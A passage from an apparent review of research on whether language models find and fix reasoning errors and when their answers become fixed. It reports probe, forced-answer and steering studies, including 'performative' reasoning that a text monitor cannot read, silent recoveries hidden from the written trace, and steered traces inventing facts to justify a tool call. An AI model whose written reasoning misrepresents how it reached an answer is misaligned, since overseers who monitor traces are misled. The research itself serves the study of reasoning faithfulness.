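*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, with the first mistake in each trace marked. On four of the tasks, people with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location only 52.9% of the time.

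The researchers then deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let it continue. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they restarted from a random step. Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The procedure also erased the error from the prefix, which a model can't do on its own.

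Von Recum and colleagues repeated the error-finding test with newer models in 2026. The table gives the percentage of traces in which each model located the first mistake. It also includes GPT-4's best result on each task across the three prompting methods Tyen and colleagues tried.

| Task | GPT-4, as reported in 2026 | GPT-4, best prompt in 2023 | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
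| Closing brackets in order | 17.1 | 44.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The first GPT-4 column overstates the progress. On at least four of the tasks, its scores match the 2023 results for a prompt that made GPT-4 name the wrong step without reasoning first. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step in turn, it did about as well as o3 on shuffled objects, but the newer models still have a large lead on arithmetic and brackets.

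Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it can find errors. A 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 25.0% at finding errors in logical deduction. On word sorting, a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length scored 50.8%, while a version without that training scored 2.8%, but the two were almost equal on arithmetic, at 76.4% and 76.0%. PaLM 2 made all the mistakes, so these scores measure how well models find another model's errors, and models may not do equally well at finding their own.

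### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to an identical error in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer or solution, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong text stands at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If a model corrects the error in the first condition but not in the second, it can't be for lack of knowledge. The measure is

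blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never corrects the error in its own reply. The average across 14 open-weight models not trained for long reasoning was 0.645. Petrova and Vejsiu try to explain this gap with their spectral account.

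Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake, sometimes a misreading of the problem. The third has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that a language model made on its own. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models. It includes a third condition, in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

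| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Altered GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real errors by another model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The gap is very large, but it may depend less on whose error it is than on whether the model has to write anything more. In the trivial questions, the planted text already gives an answer, so the model can end its reply there. A user's message always needs a response, which gives the model a fresh start. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the error's position in the conversation. The test is therefore closer to the second looks that Kang and colleagues studied, where a model has to reopen a finished answer, than to a misreading in the first line of a long trace.

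The effect of "Wait" fits this explanation, because the model can't simply stop after that word. Adding it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2% over the three sets, almost the same as the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Every item in this benchmark contains an error, however, so a prompt to reconsider can do little harm. In ordinary use, "Wait" would also follow correct answers, and the reviews in Huang and colleagues' experiment made many correct answers wrong. Adding "Wait" also helps less when models already reconsider their work. When von Recum and colleagues added it after a disturbance early in the trace, the average gain in recovery score across all seven kinds of disturbance ranged from 0.3 points for QwQ-32B to 10.9 points for EXAONE-Deep-32B.

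### Changing the model's internal state

Tsui also tried to make two small models correct errors by changing their activations directly. For each model, Tsui averaged the difference between its activations at the last token of an error when the error was in the model's own reply and when it was in the user's message. This average gives a direction in activation space that reflects where the error appears. Subtracting the direction while the model processes an error in its own reply moves its activations towards those it has when the error is the user's.

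In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on the altered GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%, and to 31.4% at a stronger setting. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The model scored 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the stronger setting closed roughly half the gap. A direction computed from GSM8K also worked on the other sets, except on trivial questions in Qwen2.5-7B, where there was little gap to close.

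At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before it made a correction, as if the wrong text were a message to answer. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that re-examination usually follows such words.

### Corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes models' need for a prompt to use what they know to the examples that developers use to train them to follow instructions. In five widely used collections of such examples, the median example contained no words like "wait", "but" and "however". In two collections of traces written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per trace. Some of this difference arises because reasoning traces are far longer, and "but" often has nothing to do with a correction.

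Stronger evidence comes from a training experiment in which Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces from a reasoning model, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The measure is a ratio, so it can also shrink if a model gets worse at correcting users' errors. That happened on two of the three sets, but most of the improvement came from the model correcting more of its own errors. On the altered GSM8K solutions, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's reply and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. More than 98% of the training traces came from outside mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than the mathematics it needed.

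This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that training on more corrective traces did not raise the repair rate. But all of their training mixtures contained traces with rechecking, and they varied only how many of the checks led to a correction. Llama rarely rechecked its work before training. A modest number of examples may be enough to establish the habit, after which more corrections add little. Kang and colleagues also counted repairs of mistakes that the models had made themselves, which are much harder to correct.

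### Errors that models make themselves

Tsui separately tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on natural errors, taken from two existing collections of mathematical and factual mistakes that these models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui put the errors in the user's message, the models gave the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems in one collection raised the range for that collection from 6.1–9.9% to just 10.5–12.5%.

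Treating every natural error as if a user had made it would therefore have fixed about one in ten of these models' errors at best. The much larger figure of 64.5% comes from errors that the models were mostly able to correct, and it doesn't measure how common such errors are. For example, when the error was in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57.6% of another model's real mistakes but only 6.4% of its own in the mathematics collection.

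Most natural errors may therefore reflect missing knowledge. Tsui is more cautious, calling the figures a lower bound and the remaining cases ambiguous. A model could know all the mathematics it needs and still misread the question the same way every time. One failed attempt also doesn't show that every attempt would fail. Still, the result agrees with the restart experiment in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, where deleting the first wrong step usually didn't produce a right answer.

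In the snowballing study by Zhang and colleagues, however, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false claims in a new session. Each claim took one step to check, and the models had made it to defend an answer they gave before any reasoning. A model is more likely to have unused knowledge about such a claim than about a long solution it got wrong after careful reasoning. The baker's misreading is more like these single claims, since checking it only requires rereading the question.

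### Right answers after a corrupted trace

A model's knowledge of an error can also affect its answer without appearing in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open-weight models. Three of them, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of GSM8K questions. In 55% to 78% of the questions, their reasoning ended with a wrong result but the answer that followed was right. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20 and the model answered $18. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected the error more often.

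The pattern remained when the researchers used new, unpublished questions, hid the question so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from, or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". These tests make it less likely that the pattern is fully explained by models memorising the answers, or by models ignoring that reasoning and solving the problem again. However, a model could still recalculate the altered sum from the numbers around it.

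The researchers also compared the models' activations during these silent recoveries with those during sound reasoning that led to a right answer. The average difference, which they call a critique vector, is associated with words like "Wait", "Nope" and "however". Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K questions with a planted error from 77% to almost 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On unaltered questions, adding it had a much smaller effect and did not always help. A 14-billion-parameter model lost one point on GSM8K and gained 1.4 points on MATH500.

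The models rarely recovered silently from their own mistakes. They followed wrong reasoning with a right answer on at most 1.9% of unaltered questions, partly because most of their reasoning was sound and needed no recovery. Among traces with a wrong result, they recovered in 0% to 11% of cases, still far below the rate for planted errors. This range is similar to the one Tsui found by moving natural errors into the user's message, although the two tests differ in many ways.

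An earlier study suggests that silent and open recovery have different causes. For *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers changed a number in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, then read the continuations by hand to see whether the models acknowledged the error. All three recovered more often when the number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. In GPT-4, the larger error made open correction more common and silent recovery less so, whereas in the other two models the increase was mostly in silent recovery. (Jia and Mu found no such effect of size in Gemma, a much smaller model.)

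Replacing ten characters in the preceding text with random ones also raised recovery in all three models, perhaps because text with typing errors is more likely to contain other mistakes. Telling the models to notice and fix mistakes had a weaker effect. It raised total recovery slightly in GPT-4 and Claude but not detectably in Llama, though it made open correction more common in all three.

As the study predicted, GPT-4 recovered most often from miscopied numbers and least often from miscalculated numbers that had already appeared twice. The error's position affected open correction much more than silent recovery. These results suggest that each repetition of a wrong value makes an open correction less likely.

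### Training models to backtrack

Training might bring out any unused ability models have to correct themselves. An early success was SCoRe, a reinforcement-learning method described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains a model to improve on its first answer in a second attempt. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. Training raised the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%, which still left about 85% of them wrong. It cut the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 15.8% to 1.4%. So the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment had failed to do.

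*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is still reasoning. The model has to state the premises, any background assumptions and the conclusion of each step. A language model translates these into formal logic, and a solver (a program that checks logical arguments) tests whether the conclusion follows. The solver assumes that the conclusion is false and looks for a contradiction with the premises. A separate check tests whether the premises come from the question. If a step scores too low, the software discards it, gives the model a note on what went wrong and has it write another.

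The premise check, which compares each step with the question, matters most when the solver has misread the question. A solver that checked only the logic would accept every line of the baker's trace after the misreading. On a set of tax-law questions, the two checks were about equally useful. Checking premises alone raised accuracy by about 11 points in both GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and checking logic alone raised it by 12.9 and 9.6 points, respectively.

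Hu and colleagues then turned the discarded steps into about 6,000 training traces, each with a faulty step followed by a special backtracking token and a version of the step that passed the checks. Unlike most earlier training sets of this kind, theirs used mistakes that models had actually made. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks was about 57.5% both with and without the solver, but 68.1% after this training.

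It is unclear how much of that gain came from learning to backtrack. The training and test questions came from the same eight benchmarks, so the model may also have learned their format. The researchers trained a second version of Qwen2.5-7B on data without backtracking, and a smaller share of its steps passed the solver's checks. That comparison measures the quality of the steps, so it doesn't show what caused the gain in accuracy.

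Fine-tuning taught Llama to do some of the checking itself, but it didn't fully replace the solver. One measure in the study credits a right answer only for the share of its steps that the solver could verify. By this measure, Llama scored 32% before fine-tuning, 39% after it, and about 47% when it used the solver without fine-tuning.

### Tests on commercial models

Tsui's main test requires writing the beginning of the model's reply (prefilling), which most commercial models don't allow. Tsui could run it on two Claude models, and found a blind spot of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

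Researchers usually can't edit a commercial model's hidden reasoning by prefilling its reply. A summary of that reasoning also doesn't let readers reliably tell whether the model corrected an error openly or silently. Researchers can still show such a model someone else's mistakes, as von Recum and colleagues did with o3, or ask it to revise a finished answer.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) took the second approach with eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to write four trick questions for a psychological test without copying known ones. When a question broke the rules, the model explained what had gone wrong and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts had the same kind of fault as the first. Chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few kinds of fault were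 very common. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more from the second attempt than the other models did.

In at least some of these failures, models seem to have the relevant knowledge but not use it. In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly wrote that it was not part of the test, and chose it again after reviewing its mistake. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked. However, language models also did the scoring, and they agreed only moderately with human raters.

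## Measurements of when the answer becomes fixed

A model's answer may become fixed long before the model writes it. If this happens a quarter of the way through a trace, later evidence can't change the answer. Researchers look for this state, called commitment, by making the model answer early, predicting its final answer from its activations, or changing those activations. These methods can give different results for the same trace because an answer can become likely well before it becomes fixed.

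### Forced answering

Forced answering means cutting a trace short and making the model answer. Researchers usually insert the marker that ends the reasoning, then the start of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Repeating this after every sentence shows when the answer last changed, which is when it became fixed. If the baker's trace is cut after line 1, the model might still answer 10, because it can reread the question. If the model answers 0 after every cut from line 3 onwards, the misreading had determined the answer by line 3.

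Lanham and colleagues called this test early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and applied it to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. These changes did not always improve the answers. Answers depended on the reasoning more for a set of logic questions than for any other set except algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by only one point. The traces averaged four sentences, so these results are weak evidence about traces that run to thousands of words.

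Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated the test on current open-weight reasoning models. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, a typical trace contained one to six brief changes in the forced answer that reversed within three sentences. The researchers therefore made a second count of only the changes that lasted several sentences. The table gives the share of traces in which, by this stricter count, the answer never changed from the one given before any reasoning.

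| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 99.6% |
| Numerical answers | 23.5% | 13.3% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, though a plain average of the four figures in the table gives 37%. Both numbers depend on the mix of tasks, because reasoning hardly ever changed the choice of tool but changed most numerical answers, which a model usually has to calculate.

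After its answer last changed, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average. This average seems to leave out traces in which the answer never changed. If it included them, nearly all the text in the tool task would count as written after the decision, but the reported share is only 57%. On three harder benchmarks, including problems from the 2026 AIME, between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after the last change.

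Forced answering has two limitations. Counting changes in a model's preferred answer misses changes in that answer's probability, which can rise from 40% to 95% while the answer stays the same. The last change can also be identified only after the trace is finished, and only for that trace. Many answers, right and wrong, changed in the regeneration experiment by Iwase and colleagues, so an answer that is stable along one trace may still depend on what the model happens to write next.

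### Probes and activation steering

Researchers can use a probe to look for the coming answer without interrupting the trace. They collect activations from many traces, label each with the answer the model eventually gave, and train the probe to predict the label. They often score the probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

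A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting a feature of the question that makes one answer likely. For example, if a model tends to answer yes to short questions, a probe that detects short questions will predict its answers without detecting a decision.

Changing the activations directly, as Tsui did with two small models, tests whether the information has any effect. This is called activation steering. For two decisions with average activations μ₊ and μ₋, a push of strength α changes the model's activations h to:

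h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

If pushing the model's activations in a given direction changes its answer, that direction has some influence on the answer. A good experiment also includes an equally large push in an unrelated direction, since any strong disturbance can disrupt reasoning. Even a successful push doesn't show when the answer became fixed. Researchers usually apply the push to every token, including those of the answer, so it may act on the answer directly.

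### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to look for a single decisive step. They cut each trace after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ, the probability it gave to its preferred answer after i sentences. They define the commitment boundary i* as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

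i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second-largest rise in the same trace, and confidence stayed high afterwards. This is better evidence that models commit suddenly than the existence of a largest rise, since every trace has one.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The benchmarks covered mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

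These positions describe only some of the models' reasoning traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which confidence rose by less than 0.5 from start to finish. Many of the excluded answers were probably fixed from the first word, so including them would have made commitment look earlier. The boundary also marks where the model settles on its final answer, whether right or wrong, so the results don't show whether wrong answers settle sooner than right ones.

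Models did revise their answers before the boundary. In about 41% of the GPT-OSS-20B traces on MATH-500, the model gave an answer other than its final one with high confidence and later dropped it. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Different traces for the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers, with a typical overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. If these temporary answers come from the problem and not from chance, a model that settles on one of them may well do so again on a second attempt.

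To test whether the text on each side of the boundary mattered, the researchers corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the 2025 AIME by adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they ended the trace at the boundary and corrupted numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. The model then had to answer immediately. With 20% of the numbers corrupted, it kept its original answer in 61% of cases in the first condition and 95% in the second. With 50% corrupted, it did so in 27% and 72% of cases.

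Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The experiment supports a weaker claim. When they corrupted the later text, the model still had the sound reasoning that had been enough to produce the answer, but when they corrupted the earlier text, they also removed the rest of the trace, which left the model no sound reasoning to use. Corrupting half the numbers in the later text also changed 28% of the answers, so that text has some effect. Scalena and colleagues caution that it may also serve purposes that forced answering can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

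### Performative reasoning

A trace can read as if the model is still working out an answer it is already confident in. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They compared predictions of the final answer at each point in a trace from a probe, from forced answering, and from a monitor, a separate language model that read only the text so far. The monitor could decline to predict if the text had not yet indicated an answer. Reasoning is performative in this sense at points where the probe can predict the answer but the monitor can't.

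The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of scientific reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the beginning of the trace and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together. The table gives the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved. A value near 0 means the answer became readable in the activations about as fast as in the text.

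| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is clear for R1 but only partial for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the gap on easy questions is also an artifact of the comparison, because the probe always makes a prediction, while the monitor makes one only after the text indicates an answer.

Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before R1 wrote anything, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python code. The probe's probability for the option that is correct in Python 2 reached 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction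 changed.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Among R1 and its smaller distilled versions, the answer was generally readable earlier in larger models. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large one can answer from memory.

### Doubt before and after commitment

Boppana and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt tend to accompany real uncertainty. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in one option started at 90% or more and never fell below that. About 2.0% of the steps in these confident traces contained backtracking, a reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the other traces.

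A ratio of about two to one is too weak to support the paper's claim that such steps occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief. If traces in both groups were equally long, roughly a quarter of all these steps would come from traces in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The less confident group also includes traces in which confidence was below 90% but never shifted by a large amount.

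Scalena and colleagues found that doubt after the boundary rarely changed anything. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of doubt both before and after it. This result is compatible with the previous one, although they seem opposed, because the previous one compares whole traces and this one compares parts of a trace. A model facing a hard question may write "wait" ten times, revise its answer after two of them, and go on writing "wait" once the answer is settled. Its trace then contains more doubt than the trace for an easy question, and some real revisions, but most of the doubts don't change the answer.

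Boppana and colleagues tested whether expressions of doubt coincide with changes in belief, and their results fit this account. They looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probe's leading prediction within ten steps of an expression of doubt. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere, which suggests that R1 was describing a change that had already happened. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B, doubt tended to come before the shift, and the results varied with the length of the window. Frequent doubt is therefore some evidence that a model was uncertain at some point in the trace, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model is uncertain when it writes the word.

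The studies also disagree about whether the model or the difficulty of the question matters more, perhaps because they used different questions. Scalena and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which excluded much of the easy recall that Boppana and colleagues' contrast depends on.

### Decisions present before reasoning

If a probe can predict the answer at the start of a trace, the model may have chosen it before writing a word. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this with a simple decision about whether to call a software tool in response to a request. They probed two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first reasoning token. At each model's best layer, the probes scored above 0.90 on both benchmarks. The score dropped at about the 5% point of the trace and recovered by the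 end. In more than 80% of cases, the probe made the same prediction before and after the reasoning.

According to the paper's summary, steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the range in the detailed results was 11% to 79%. Steering with an unrelated direction of similar strength changed no decisions.

When steering changed a decision, the trace often included reasons for the new one. In one example, a user asked to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it decided that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response. Two language models classified the changes in the traces. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the trace contained invented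 facts, settings or intentions that justified the call.

These results show that the model encodes information about the decision early and that the direction encoding it affects the decision, but they don't show that the reasoning has no effect. Steering changed Qwen3-4B's decisions more often when the model reasoned first than when it didn't. On one benchmark, it produced unnecessary tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the decision had been final before the trace began, reasoning should have made little difference to these rates. The text written under steering may have helped change the decision. The early signal may also come partly from the request itself, since some requests in one benchmark offered no tools.

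Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar tests on five ordinary instruction-following models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models to reason before giving one of two answers. The table shows how well probes could predict the models' answers before they reasoned, and how often the models changed a correct answer when the researchers replaced their reasoning. Each range covers the five models.

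| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Changed when reasoning was removed | Changed when reasoning was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, probes could predict the models' answers almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach them. Yet when given misleading reasoning, the models abandoned the right answer more than half the time. Cox and colleagues describe the models as holding the answer "defeasibly". An answer that a probe can easily read before the trace begins may therefore be only a leaning that is easy to overturn.

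Steering changed these models' answers more often than a random push of the same size did. Some of the resulting traces invented a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others drew a conclusion that did not follow from their true premises. But in a random sample of 200 changed answers, a language-model judge classed 108 as having both faults, so steering often damaged both the premises and the inference.

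The effect nearly vanished in GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. Its early answers were harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and even on that task steering had almost no more effect than a random push. Cox and colleagues suggest that training with reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning. This is only a hypothesis, because they tested one reasoning model with one method of steering, but Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered two other reasoning models on a different kind of decision.

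### A decision that forms during reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026) give a clear counterexample in *Why2Speak*. They had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe of its activations predicted its decision with a score of 0.664. A classifier using only the conversation's text scored 0.631, so the activations contained little evidence of a decision beyond what could be predicted from the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

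The low score at the start is more informative than the score at the end, where a probe can detect a decision that the trace has already stated. Mendi and Bent also trained another version of the same model to decide directly, without reasoning. A probe at the same point in that version scored 0.997, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

Qwen3-8B needed to reason to do this task well. Without reasoning, it chose to speak in 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. This fits the other studies, where the answer tends to be readable early if the model can reach it without reasoning. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, too, the probes did worst on logical deduction, the task on which reasoning generally helped most.

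Mendi and Bent also show that when a trace is cut short, the forced answer can reflect what the model does when it can't reason normally, instead of what it had concluded so far. Cutting traces short changed many of the model's decisions, but replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Disturbing the usual format pushed the model back towards its default of speaking nearly every time. In a comparison that accounted for this, the content of the reasoning still had a modest effect on the decision.

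### Early commitment as a saving

A model that knows the answer gains little from further reasoning, so committing early is not in itself a mistake, and stopping the model at that point can save much of the computation. Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%. On MMLU-Redux, this kept 97% of R1's normal accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. Datta and colleagues could save about 500 tokens per query with Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy loss of less than 2%.

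Stopping early saves fewer tokens when the later text still affects the answer, or when a probe misclassifies a temporary answer as final. Scalena and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS-20B when a probe indicated that its answer was fixed. On logic puzzles, this saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. On MATH-500, a stricter rule that required five such readings in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the model's accuracy.

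Confirmatory reflection, which leaves the answer unchanged, is mostly harmless for the same reason. It becomes a problem when the model has settled on a wrong answer.

### When the early answer is wrong

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The user has to drive, because the car must be there. Jo asked the question 210 times, with five different sets of instructions and with reasoning switched on or off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving ten times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six.

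Reasoning helped a little, since nine of the ten correct answers came with it switched on. Even so, 85% to 100% of the sampled answers with reasoning were wrong, depending on the instructions. In one trace, the model considered walking speed, weather and effort, then wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." and moved on. Like the baker's trace, it had adopted a wrong reading of the task and never tested it. (An earlier run with a limit of 1,024 tokens had made reasoning look more helpful. The limit had cut off 31 traces before they gave an answer, and these did not count as wrong.)

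To look for the answer before the model wrote it, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 traces, compared with four of 23 readings from unrelated texts. The 15 included five of the six traces that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. But these five mismatches could also mean that the oracle is unreliable. Its success depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question, and the study covers only one model and one problem.

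Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) provide evidence from more questions in *The Image Still Has a Say*. They studied models that answer questions about images, where the evidence against a wrong reading stays available throughout. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly and scored every option at five points in the trace. The table gives the average scores for the first two points.

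| Part of the trace written | Right option | Wrong option finally chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.268 |
| First 25% | 0.266 | 0.285 |

On average, the wrong option overtook the right one within the first quarter of the trace and stayed ahead to the end. Pan and colleagues had selected traces that ended with the wrong option, so it had to take the lead at some point, and only the timing is informative. The margins are very small, however, and the average can favor the wrong option early even if many individual traces switch to it late. The wrong option led continuously from the midpoint to the end in only 33.8% of the errors, so by this measure early commitment accounts for at most about a third of them.

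The image continued to favour the right answer. The researchers measured its influence by replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture and recording how far each option's score fell. By the end of the trace, the real image was adding 0.074 to the right option's score, about twice as much as at the start, and 0.015 to the wrong option's. However, the written reasoning outweighed the image's effect.

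Pan and colleagues then tried to correct the answer without changing the trace. As the model wrote its final answer, their method shifted some of the model's attention from the text supporting the chosen option to the parts of the image most relevant to the question. Across six models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points. Having the model answer again from the same trace added only 0.4 points in tests on one of the models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers wrong. Some wrong answers could therefore still be corrected after the whole trace had been written, but most stayed wrong even when the method directed more attention to the evidence against them.

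## Whether early commitment explains confusions between adjacent categories

In the image questions that Pan and colleagues studied, the wrong option beat the right one by a very small average margin. Such small margins are common in classification because some labels share most of their defining features or are next to each other on a scale. When models choose a wrong label, they often choose an adjacent one. Early commitment could explain why. A model might pick a label based on the first cue and keep it because later evidence for the adjacent label seldom contradicts the first choice outright.

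### How weak revision could favour neighbours

Suppose a model sorts messages to an online shop, and one message opens with "My parcel hasn't arrived." From this sentence alone, the model gives "late delivery" a probability of 0.60, "lost parcel" 0.35 and "payment problem" 0.05. The customer then adds that the tracking page has not changed for a week, which is twice as likely if the parcel is lost as if it is late.

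To update correctly, the model should multiply the probability of "lost parcel" by 2 and compare the results. A model that gives later evidence too little weight behaves as if it raised the strength of that evidence to a power w below 1:

new score = old score × (strength of evidence)ʷ

The table gives the scores with full weight (w = 1) and with w = 0.7. It also covers a different second sentence, where the customer writes that the shop rejected her card, which favours "payment problem" by 50 to 1. The scores do not add up to 1, but only their order matters.

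| Later evidence | Weight | Late delivery | Lost parcel | Payment problem |
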